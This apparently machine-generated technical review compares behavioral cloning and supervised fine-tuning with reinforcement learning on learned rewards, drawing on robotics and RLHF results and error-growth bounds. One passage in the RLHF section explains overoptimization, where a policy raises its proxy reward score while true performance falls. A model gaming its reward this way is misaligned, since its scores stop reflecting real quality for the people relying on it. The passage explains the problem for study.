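# When reinforcement learning from a learned reward beats imitation: locomotion, dexterous manipulation and question answering

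## What is compared when a learned reward is set against imitation?

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded examples of a task. Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt the task and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score, or reward, is easy to define for chess but hard to define for a helpful answer or a neatly opened door, so engineers often train a second network, called a reward model, on data to produce it. Training with a reward model takes more work than imitation, because engineers have to build the reward model and the first model has to attempt the task repeatedly. The extra work improves performance on some tasks but not others. Published results are hard to compare because the method with the learned reward has often had more data, labels or practice than the imitation baseline.

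### One vocabulary for robots and text

A policy is the trained model that chooses actions. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, for example, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained policies to open a door with a simulated five-fingered hand, among other tasks. At each step the policy receives a state, which describes the hand and the door, and returns an action, which is a set of commands to the joints. The horizon is the number of successive decisions in an attempt, which is exactly 200 for this task. A demonstration is a step-by-step recording of a person or another trained policy doing the task. Orsini and colleagues used both kinds and found that demonstrations from trained policies were a poor substitute for human ones.

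The same terms apply to question answering. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. In their example, the text begins "The color of the sky", the policy picks "is" and then "blue", and the attempt ends after these two decisions. A demonstration here is a question paired with a good answer.

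A language model can practice anywhere using only computation, because adding a token to a text has one known result. Practicing a hand movement also requires a simulator or a real door to show what the movement will do.

### The imitation loss

Behavioral cloning, the standard form of imitation learning in robotics, predicts the demonstrator's action from the current state. Its loss is

L(cloning) = − average over demonstrated pairs (s, a) of log π(a | s)

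where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what the demonstrator did. Joint commands are continuous numbers, and for a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width the loss amounts to the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated command.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model uses a question x and a demonstrated answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ:

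L(SFT) = − average over pairs (x, y) of [ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁) ]

Each term is a cloning term in which the state is the question plus the tokens so far and the action is the next demonstrated token. If a model assigns "is" a probability of 0.5 and then "blue" a probability of 0.8, the continuation "is blue" has probability 0.4 and the loss is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916.

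*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents SFT as behavioral cloning in this way. It also shows that minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's answers and the policy's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so at best this loss produces a faithful copy of the demonstrator, including its faults. The loss also covers only states that the demonstrator visited, so errors can compound when one mistake leads the policy into unfamiliar states, where it makes more.

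### Three sources of a learned reward

**A discriminator.** Adversarial imitation trains a network to tell the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's, and pays the policy for behavior that the network takes for demonstrated. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out the loop:

1. The current policy attempts the task in the environment.
2. An update to the discriminator improves its separation of these attempts from the demonstrations.
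3. The policy takes one reinforcement learning step, with the discriminator's output as its reward, and the loop starts again.

Let D be the discriminator's probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator. A common reward is −ln(1−D), which equals 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. (Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability and minimize a cost of ln D, which is equivalent.) The reward changes throughout training. Once the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's, it outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is constant and no longer guides the policy.

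The choice of reward formula can build in information about the task. Every value of −ln(1−D) is positive, so a policy collects more reward by keeping the attempt going. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, attempts could end early if the robot fell over or dropped a pen, and longer attempts went with better behavior. Without a correction for early endings, this reward did much better on those tasks than the alternatives, which suggested to them that the bias toward longer attempts drove much of the learning. Part of a gain over cloning on a walking task may therefore come from a formula that favors staying upright.

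**A preference model.** Here people, or another model, compare two answers or two attempts and pick the better one. The reward model gives each a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the first answer has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chose the first answer, and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. A score has no meaning on its own because only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

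For language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward learned from people's preferences between answers. Sun and van der Schaar point out that people choose between two answers more readily than they write a full one, and Zeng and colleagues say that a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset typically costs more than a preference dataset. Comparing the two methods by number of examples can therefore hide a difference in budget.

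A **success model** estimates the probability that an attempt has reached its goal. It learns from attempts labeled 1 or 0, and training penalizes confident wrong guesses. In question answering, the label can record whether an answer was correct. A **progress model** estimates how far along the task is. If a hand has turned the handle but not yet pulled, the success model might give 0 and the progress model 0.4. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that progress is harder to estimate because the same camera image can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the task and on what the robot did before. But a progress model gives the policy feedback during a long attempt, not only at its end.

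*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) lists progress labels, success signals, trajectory comparisons and stage annotations among the sources that recent robot reward models learn from. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that need no new labels and instead use the time elapsed in a successful demonstration as a stand-in for progress.

### From a reward to a better policy

Given a reward model, reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle. The policy samples an attempt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In REINFORCE, the simplest of the algorithms that Zeng and colleagues cover, the update for an answer y follows

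r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make y more probable. SFT moves along the same kind of gradient. But SFT takes y from a demonstrator and always pushes its probability up, while REINFORCE takes y from the policy itself and lets the score set the size of the push.

A common refinement subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the other answers sampled for the same question. Four answers with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 then receive weights of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, so the policy moves toward its best answer and away from its worst. Plain SFT has no negative weights because its data contain only answers to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) emphasizes that SFT adjusts a model token by token, while RLHF scores the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid.

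In language work the policy usually starts as the SFT model, and a penalty keeps it nearby. The objective becomes

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favors answers that were improbable under the old one. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that trains too hard against it can raise its score while its true performance falls (overoptimization).

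In the exact solution to this objective, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). If the starting policy gives only two answers, equally often, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the probability of the higher-scoring answer rises from 50% to 55% when β is 5, to 73% when β is 1, and to over 99% when β is 0.2. An answer that the starting policy would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. The results of this kind of training therefore depend on both the reward model and the starting policy.

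Ho and Ermon's original adversarial imitation method, by contrast, started from random networks, so there was no competent policy to stay close to. They also used a KL limit, but it applied only to the change in each update, so the total change over the whole run had no limit.

A reward model can also help without any further training. In best-of-n, the policy produces n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose each answer to a question is right 30% of the time, independently of the others, and the reward model always scores right answers above wrong ones. Best-of-4 then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Real reward models fall short of that, and the extra answers must be generated for every question. Sun and van der Schaar report that best-of-n can be competitive with reinforcement learning, so it is a useful control for measuring how much the reward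 model helps through selection alone, before any policy has trained on its scores. The method suits text better than manipulation, because a robot cannot undo the grasps that score poorly.

### What a fair comparison must state

The gain from a learned reward is the true task performance after reinforcement learning on that reward, minus that of a stated imitation baseline. It depends on the choice of baseline and on what each method was given. The 2016 adversarial imitation experiments and the usual RLHF pipeline make quite different comparisons.

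| | Adversarial imitation, 2016 experiments | Usual RLHF pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Same set as the cloning baseline | Same set as the SFT baseline |
| Extra labels | None | Preference comparisons |
| Practice | Many simulated attempts; none for cloning | Many sampled answers; none for SFT |
| Starting policy | Random network | The SFT model |
| Yardstick | The task's true cost function | Human raters or a judge model |

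Two methods given the same demonstrations may not train on the same share of them. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, cloning trained on 70% of each set of demonstrations and held out the other 30% to decide when to stop training. Holding out data is sensible, but the loss is noticeable when a set contains only a handful of demonstrations.

A comparison of a learned reward with imitation should count any extra labels that one method uses. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It compares a cloning method with several learned progress rewards and states that the rewards are "not supervision-matched" to that method, because they may use progress labels, comparisons of segments or examples derived from failures. It counts the preference and success signals of one of them, RoboMeter, as additional supervision.

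In robotics, the largest hidden difference between the methods being compared is how much practice they get. Ho and Ermon gave their three reward-based methods the same amount of interaction with the simulator, so the comparison among those three is even, but cloning had none. They report that the adversarial method needed about as much simulation as training the demonstrator from the true reward. They therefore compared demonstrations plus a great deal of practice with demonstrations alone. Adding practice is useful when demonstrations are scarce and simulation is easy to run, but it could be a bad trade on a physical robot.

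Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy had a very small overall benefit in most environments, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The initial advantage usually disappeared early in training because the updates came from a discriminator and a value estimator that were still random. In RLHF, the reward model is already trained when reinforcement learning begins, and the standard method starts from the SFT model, which is also the natural baseline.

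A rising score on the learned reward shows only that the optimizer works, so comparing the policy with imitation requires a separate measure of performance. Simulated tasks usually come with one, though it can miss the demonstrator's purpose. In the door task, for example, demonstrators sometimes stopped slightly before the door was open enough to earn the full environment reward. Question answering has to rely on human raters, known correct answers or a judge model, and a judge model may make the same mistakes as the reward model. The reward model's accuracy is not an adequate measure either. Zhang and colleagues note that a reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress estimator can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

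### Old demonstrations or new judgments

A discriminator in the standard loop is trained on the same demonstrations as the cloning baseline, with no added human judgments about what good behavior looks like. Any gain must therefore come from the policy's practice, from the different way the method uses the demonstrations, or from information about the task built into the reward formula.

Preference comparisons add information about quality that the demonstrations did not contain, and a gain may owe more to that information than to reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues write that models with SFT alone generally do worse than models that go on to RLHF, and they credit this partly to exploration beyond the SFT data. This is a sound guide to practice, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the RLHF models also had the comparisons. A better test also gives the supervised models the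 new information, for instance by fine-tuning them on the answers that the reward model ranks highest, or by cloning only the attempts labelled successful.

Some success and progress models learn only from demonstrations of the task, while others also use outside data. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes a robot reward learned from successful demonstrations alone, without failure annotations or progress labels. The model predicts the next change that a successful execution would produce and scores the observed change by how well it matches. *RARM* (2026) turns a single successful demonstration into a progress reward, but only after training its comparison network on general-purpose videos. RoboMeter builds on a pretrained vision-language model. Rewards like these last two draw on knowledge from sources other than demonstrations of the task or judgments about it, so a cloned policy without comparable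 pretraining is a weak baseline.

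## Why do imitated policies drift, and when does a learned reward prevent it?

Reinforcement learning from a learned reward can beat cloning even when the discriminator and the cloned policy learn from the same demonstrations. The oldest explanation is compounding error, in which a cloned policy's mistakes lead it to states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. Training against a learned reward lets the policy practice in the states that its own mistakes produce. How much this helps depends on how fast errors grow with the horizon, and theoretical results range from no growth to exponential growth.

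### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, that the demonstrator pays nothing, and that the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability e in the states along the demonstrator's path. In the worst case a single wrong action ruins the rest of the attempt, and the argument runs as follows:

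1. The first mistake comes at step t with probability at most e.
2. From then on the policy pays at most 1 at each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps.
3. Adding this up over all t gives an expected cost of at most e · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e · T(T + 1)/2, which is no more than e · T².

If the chance of a mistake is e = 0.001 per step and an attempt lasts T = 200 steps, the upper limit on expected cost is e · T² = 40, a fifth of the maximum possible cost of 200. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be e · T = 0.2. Doubling the number of steps raises the 40 to 160 but the 0.2 only to 0.4. The limit of 40 is loose because only about 18% of attempts contain any mistake. The exact expected cost for this worst case is 18.8, and it still grows almost quadratically with the number of steps.

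Whether the loss is closer to 40 or 0.2 depends on whether the policy can recover from mistakes. A car that drifts toward the edge of the lane loses very little if it steers back, but loses the rest of the race if it leaves the road. Data aggregation, or DAgger, is one way to teach recovery. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learned policy acts, the expert supplies the correct action for the states it reached, and the policy retrains on the enlarged dataset. If one wrong action adds at most μ to the total loss when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the bound becomes μ · e · T. This is 0.2 when μ is 1, but 40 again when μ is 200, so even expert corrections don't help much if mistakes are irreversible.

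### Matching the states that a policy visits

Adversarial imitation does not need an expert available to answer queries during training. It compares the states and actions that the policy produces with those that the demonstrator produces. The expected cost of an attempt with T steps is T times the average cost per step, weighted by the share of steps that the policy spends on each combination of state and action. If the policy's shares differ from the demonstrator's by ε (the fraction of steps that would have to be reassigned to make them match), their expected costs differ by at most ε · T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this is 0.2. The bound grows linearly with T because ε already includes the drift. A policy that leaves the demonstrated path spends its later steps in states that the demonstrator never visits, and a discriminator can detect those states.

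The linear bound does not make adversarial imitation 200 times better, because e and ε measure different errors. The cloning error e counts wrong actions in the demonstrator's states, while ε measures the mismatch over whole attempts, including the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to. In the worst case above, a cloned policy with e = 0.001 spends 9.4% of its steps off the path, so its ε is 0.094. The linear bound for that policy is 0.094 × 200 = 18.8, the same value calculated before. The bound helps only if training pushes ε lower than cloning would, which takes practice, a sensitive discriminator and enough demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's shares. Having too few demonstrations for that estimate matters most in locomotion.

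A learner needs practice to benefit from a learned reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) cites earlier proofs that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, can depend less on the horizon. Those proofs assume that the learner either knows the dynamics or can interact with the environment.

### When cloning avoids the penalty

Foster and colleagues also reexamined the quadratic bound itself. They accept that it is tight for a given per-step error, since Ross and Bagnell found a task with only three states that attains it. But an engineer starts with a number of demonstrations, not with an error rate. For a deterministic demonstrator, and with probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss cloning on n demonstrations falls short of the demonstrator's total reward by at most

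8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from, a measure of how complex the policy class is. The horizon, T, does not appear in this expression, but the older analysis has a similar one with an extra factor of T.

The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose a cloned policy makes at least one mistake in 2% of its 200-step attempts. If those attempts are wrong at every step, the per-step error is 0.02, but there are no correct steps left for the mistakes to ruin, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 200 = 4. If each of those attempts instead contains a single mistake that ruins what follows, the per-step error is only 0.02 / 200 = 0.0001, and the expected loss is again 0.0001 × 200² = 4.

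The proof therefore works with whole attempts. Log loss adds up log-probabilities along each demonstration, so minimizing it fits the probability of complete demonstrations. A deterministic demonstrator and the cloned policy visit the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in an attempt is the same whichever of them is acting, so moving from the demonstrator's states to the policy's doesn't increase it.

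The result requires the policy class to contain the demonstrator's policy (realizability). The complexity of the class must also not grow with the horizon, which is plausible when one network serves every step but not when each step has its own policy. The result also depends on reward scale and randomness. For log-loss cloning, the table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy grows, both in the worst case and when realizability holds.

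| Demonstrator and policy class | Total reward has a fixed limit | Every step can earn a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one network for all steps | No growth | T |
| Deterministic, a separate policy for each step | T | T² |
| Random, one network for all steps | No growth | T² |

Part of the growth in the right-hand column comes only from how reward is scaled. A policy that loses 5% of the available reward loses 0.05 if success is worth 1 in total, and 10 if each of 200 steps is worth 1. Randomness in the demonstrator makes a more substantive difference. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n with a deterministic demonstrator but generally to 1/√n with a random one, so halving it in the random case takes four times as many demonstrations. Human demonstrators vary from one attempt to the next, so they belong in the last row. That row improves to T if no single action changes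 the expected reward by much.

Foster and colleagues also considered the case of a deterministic demonstrator, one network for all steps and a reward at each step. They proved that no imitation method can then guarantee error that grows more slowly than linearly with the horizon on every task, even when the dynamics are known or the demonstrator can be queried. Adversarial imitation, in which the policy practices against a discriminator, therefore has no general advantage over log-loss cloning in how error grows with the horizon. Any gain from it must come from a violated condition or from favorable structure in the particular task.

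Experiments by Foster and colleagues partly support the theory. When they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure walks by moving its joints, the shortfall barely changed. As the horizon grew, the shortfall fell slightly in the Atari game Beamrider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples, and rose a little in a driving game with obstacles. It rose most clearly in the one text task, in which a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this rise to the demonstrator, because longer strings require a more complex policy, and a rough measure of complexity based on the network's weights grew with the horizon.

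These conditions favored cloning because the demonstrators were trained networks, the imitators had the same architecture, and the researchers removed the demonstrators' randomness in the walking and Atari tasks. The walking result shows that compounding error is not inevitable in locomotion, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a robot copies a person.

Realizability is probably the condition that fails most often in practice. A robot policy may lack information that the demonstrator had, and a small language model may be unable to represent the writing of a larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that the horizon penalty then returns. Ignoring constants, if the best model in the class has a squared distance of 0.001 from the target distribution, log-loss training can produce a model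 whose squared distance is 0.001 times the number of tokens, or 0.2 for a 200-token answer.

Training with any loss that is a sum over tokens can produce a penalty that grows at least in proportion to T, so switching to another such loss does not remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues identify a method that avoids this growth in principle by solving a min-max problem over whole sequences, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the penalty for a simple class of language models.

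### Continuous actions can make small errors grow exponentially

All of these bounds count an action as right or wrong, or use an equivalent measure of distance. This is reasonable for tokens but not for joint commands, because a policy that outputs 0.503 where the demonstrator chose 0.500 is counted as wrong, and no finite number of demonstrations will make it match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which n samples bring the average error down to about 1/n while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Whether the remaining error matters depends on how the physical system responds to small deviations.

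Simchowitz and colleagues proved that cloning can fail even when the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control. In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially. If a deviation of 1 cm shrinks by a tenth at every step, it is down to 0.35 cm after ten steps. Yet for some stable tasks of this kind, any policy whose output varies smoothly with the state, with at most a fixed amount of added noise, has an execution error over T steps at least proportional to 1.05^T times the training error, up to a ceiling. Ignoring constants, a training error of 0.001 leads to an execution error of 1 after 142 steps.

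The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The demonstrator moves along a line and never strays sideways, so the data contain no sideways corrections. Let z be the policy's sideways deviation, and a the strength of the correction it has to guess. For one setting of the construction, a policy that copies the demonstrator along the line changes z as follows:

- in system 1, the next deviation is (1.5 + a) · z
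- in system 2, the next deviation is (−0.875 + a) · z

The demonstrator knows which system it is in, so it would choose a = −1.5 in system 1 or a = 0.875 in system 2 to remove the deviation at once. The learner doesn't know which system it is in, and if it picks −1.5 in system 2, the deviation more than doubles and flips sign at every step. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the deviation by about 1.19 per step in either system, which makes it nearly a thousand times larger after 40 steps. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems are stable on their own, but it would imitate the demonstrator poorly.

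If the system is unstable without control, the error can grow as fast as 2^T over T steps, and at that rate an error of 0.001 reaches about 1 after ten steps. A learner with only ordinary demonstrations cannot avoid this by changing its policy class or algorithm. The negative results also cover offline reinforcement learning, and inverse reinforcement learning without further contact with the environment. Learning a reward from demonstrations is therefore not enough to prevent drift, because the learner also needs to find out how the environment responds to its mistakes. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, and practice can provide some of that knowledge. They leave open the benefits and limits of practice in continuous control, so they do not prove in general that reinforcement learning on a learned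 reward removes exponential growth.

These are worst-case results about constructed systems, and the flat curve for Walker2d shows that a continuous task need not behave this way. But they explain why a low training loss is weak evidence that a robot policy will work. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a cloned policy on their stable construction, its validation loss fell during training while its performance in execution got worse.

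### Remedies that need no reward

Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies did better on the same system. Action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them out before the next observation, avoided the exponential growth. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, also did better than ordinary cloning. Their randomness can depend on the state, and a one-dimensional example shows why this might help. Suppose either of two opposite corrections could be right, and the policy picks between them with equal probability at every step. The wrong correction more than doubles the deviation, but the right one removes it, so after ten steps the chance of still being off course is 1 in 1,024.

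*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the system is stable on its own and the action chunks are long enough, execution error stays within a constant factor of the training error, whatever the horizon. The chunks can be quite short, but the policy has to execute them, because predicting ten actions and using only the first does not help. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate.

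For unstable systems, the recommended fix is to add noise to the demonstrator's commands during some recordings, but store the commands the demonstrator intended. The dataset then includes examples of how to recover from small deviations. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly, and in a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than those methods. The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who can cope with the noise.

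The reason chunking works on real tasks is somewhat uncertain. A common explanation is that it shortens the effective horizon, since a policy that acts in chunks of ten makes a tenth as many decisions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They ran delayed policies, which made a new decision at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. These policies performed as well as chunking or better, even though they made as many decisions as an ordinary cloned policy.

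Lazzati and colleagues find that chunking reduces compounding error, but acting on older observations reduces it too. The demonstrators' delays also contribute, because the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. So in manipulation, a gain over single-step cloning may have little to do with the horizon, and a comparison that gives chunking only to the method with the learned reward would be unfair.

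### Predictions for the three kinds of task

**Locomotion** comes closest to the conditions in which drift is dangerous. A legged robot's dynamics are unstable, so it tends to fall unless it corrects its balance many times a second. Walking usually earns reward at every step, so an early fall loses almost all of it. Chunking is a poor remedy because it delays corrections, and its guarantee holds only for systems that are stable without them. The theory therefore predicts that a learned reward with practice will bring a substantial gain when demonstrations are few and show no recoveries. The gain should shrink as demonstrations accumulate, and it should be small if the demonstrated gait absorbs minor disturbances, which may be why cloning still performed well over 500 steps in Walker2d. If drift causes the gain, the gain should also grow with the horizon when the number of demonstrations is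 fixed.

In **dexterous manipulation**, a low-level controller usually tracks the commanded position and keeps the motion stable while the hand moves through free space. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues treat this kind of control as the natural case for chunking, so a learned reward should add little there. During contact, however, a tiny change in the action can produce a jump in the outcome. For example, a finger placed a millimeter too far to one side may slip off an object it would otherwise have gripped. This violates the smoothness that the guarantees for continuous actions assume, and the theory gives no growth rate for this case.

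A dropped object may also be impossible to retrieve, so mistakes matter even in a short task. At most, the theory suggests that practice should help when failures come from contact states missing from the demonstrations, provided that the policy can practice with realistic contact. If a simulator gets friction wrong, the policy may learn corrections that fail on the real hand.

**Question answering** has fully known dynamics, since each new token extends the text. No physical process magnifies a small error, and the imitator can match the demonstrator's tokens exactly, so the exponential results for continuous control do not apply. The total reward for an answer is also usually limited. If a correct answer is worth 1 and any error makes it worth 0, an error rate of 0.001 per token over 200 tokens lowers the expected reward by at most about 0.18. In a 200-step task with a reward of 1 at each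 step, the same error rate could lower it by 18.8.

Drift can still happen in text. A model usually cannot take back a token, so an early error stays in the context and influences everything after it. The model may have room to correct the error in a long derivation, but not in a one-line answer. The theory predicts that drift will matter most for long answers from models too limited to represent their demonstrators. The limit that Rohatgi and colleagues proved for token-by-token losses does not apply to a reward for the whole answer, though their work does not show that reinforcement learning does better. For short answers from a capable model, reduced drift is unlikely to explain a large gain from reinforcement learning. A better explanation is that judging an answer may be easier to learn than producing one, or that the preference labels contain information that the demonstrations lack.

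## How much does a learned reward add in locomotion?

The best-known evidence for a learned reward in locomotion comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), who trained five simulated bodies to move. Their adversarial method nearly matched the demonstrator with datasets so small that cloning often did no better than random actions. Later work showed that the size of this gain depends heavily on how the methods are tested. Cloning does much better with complete demonstrations, and part of the adversarial method's success can come from a reward that favors staying upright.

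### The 2016 experiments

Hopper, the simplest of the five bodies, jumps on one leg and takes three joint commands. HalfCheetah and Walker each have two legs, and Ant has four. Humanoid takes 17 joint commands, and its state contains 376 numbers. The demonstrations came from policies that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. A full attempt can last 1,000 steps, but each demonstration in the datasets contained only about 50 state-action pairs.

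The table shows average scores, rescaled so that random actions score 0 and the demonstrator scores 100. Each cell lists the score for cloning, then the score for adversarial imitation.

| Body | 4 demonstrations | 11 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −4 / 101 | 19 / 96 | 63 / 106 | 84 / 108 |
| Hopper | 1 / 101 | 28 / 101 | 54 / 101 | 95 / 100 |
| Walker | 0 / 73 | 89 / 102 | 19 / 104 | 24 / 102 |
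| Ant | 39 / 76 | 73 / 79 | 62 / 72 | 77 / 98 |

The Humanoid task used larger datasets. Cloning scored 13 with 80 demonstrations, 37 with 160 and 59 with 240, while adversarial imitation scored between 106 and 108 at all three sizes.

On three of the bodies, the gap between the adversarial method and cloning narrows steadily as demonstrations are added. It falls from about 105 points to 24 on HalfCheetah, from 100 to 5 on Hopper, and from 93 to about 50 on Humanoid. Nearly all of this change comes from improvement in cloning, because the adversarial method was already close to its best score with the smallest dataset.

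Ant and Walker show no such trend. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 89 with 11 demonstrations to 19 with 18 demonstrations, a drop more likely due to chance variation in training than to the extra data. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs on their small tasks, but the scores for these larger bodies reflect only 50 attempts per trained policy. Individual scores in the table are therefore weak evidence, though the learned reward's overall advantage is too consistent to be due to chance.

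The adversarial method needed its more flexible reward on the harder bodies, so practice alone does not explain its advantage. The two older reward-learning methods in the study practiced just as much, but they can only build the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. With four demonstrations they reached 100 and 86 on Hopper, but on Ant they did worse than random actions at every dataset size.

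It also needed a lot of simulated practice. Four demonstrations supply about 200 state-action pairs, but training took 25 million simulated steps for each of the four smaller bodies and 75 million for Humanoid. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the number of steps needed about tenfold by training on stored steps from earlier attempts.

On one task in the 2016 study, Reacher, cloning did better than adversarial imitation. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, so nothing can fall over. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11, compared with −4 for the demonstrator and −43 for random actions. Adversarial imitation scored −67, or −32 with the best setting of an added term that rewards randomness.

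### What happens with complete demonstrations?

The demonstrations were short because Ho and Ermon had kept only some of the steps. Kostrikov and colleagues reproduced this by keeping one step in every 20 from a random starting point, which reduces a 1,000-step demonstration to 50 steps. They explain that the purpose was to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with the adversarial method when it has the full trajectories.

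In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested cloning on standard locomotion tasks with a single complete demonstration. It did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. When they added weight decay, a small penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the demonstrator.

Cloning can do this because the simulator is almost deterministic and every attempt starts in nearly the same position. If the policy copies the first action well, it arrives close to the second state in the demonstration, where it has another example to follow. It can retrace the whole path without ever needing to recover. Thinning removes 19 of every 20 examples, so the policy has to guess what to do in between, and its guesses may carry it off the path. A policy trained adversarially can learn what to do in the gaps through practice. Kostrikov and colleagues' method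 still worked with ten thinned demonstrations in Li and colleagues' tests.

The 2016 comparison therefore understates what cloning can do on these benchmarks, since an engineer who records a robot normally has every step. But the benchmarks are unusually easy for cloning. A real robot meets uneven ground, gets pushed and starts from different positions, so it can't just retrace one path. Li and colleagues call for tests with random dynamics and more varied starting states.

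Li and colleagues also studied what a learned reward contributes without practice. ValueDice, a method derived from adversarial imitation, had appeared to beat cloning when both used only recorded demonstrations. They traced the difference to ValueDice's regularization, and cloning matched it once they added weight decay. They also proved that, for a related method with a single demonstration and no practice, the cloned policy is the only optimal solution. The objective then applies only to states in the demonstration.

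### Why one demonstration can be enough

A method that practices gets guidance about the other states from what happens next. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a small example, presented here as a balancing task.

A robot takes two steps. At each step it leans left or right with equal probability and chooses between two actions. The correct action earns 1 point and keeps the robot upright, while the wrong one earns nothing and makes it fall permanently. In both of the two demonstrations, the robot leans left at the first step. At the second step, it leans left in one demonstration and right in the other.

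With a separate policy for each step, cloning has no example of a right lean at the first step, so it picks an action at random when one occurs. The robot leans right at that step half the time and the guess is wrong half the time, so the robot has a 25% chance of losing both points, an expected loss of 0.5 points out of 2.

The adversarial method compares how often the policy and the demonstrations visit each state and action, and minimizes the sum of the absolute differences. Let β be the probability that it chooses the right action in the missing case:

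- The mismatch at the first step is 1 for any β, because half the robot's attempts start with a right lean and none of the demonstrations do.
- The mismatch at the second step is 1 − β, because a fall puts the robot on the ground, where the demonstrator never was.

The total is 2 − β, which is smallest when β = 1. The policy learns the right action for a state that no demonstration covered at that step, because the wrong action causes a visible mismatch one step later.

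Xu and colleagues prove that, for a class of tasks in which a wrong action leads to a permanent bad state, the adversarial method's expected loss is at most about one step's reward, however long the attempt. In a simulated case with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, cloning lost 999 of 1,000 points and the adversarial method lost 0.7. The adversarial method did well even though one demonstration gave a very poor estimate of how often the demonstrator visited each state, so an accurate estimate is not always necessary.

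The adversarial method's advantage disappears when actions affect the current reward but not the next state, because later steps contain no information about earlier mistakes. In one such task with a single demonstration, the method lost 49.5 points over 100 steps and 990 over 2,000, about half of the available reward in both cases.

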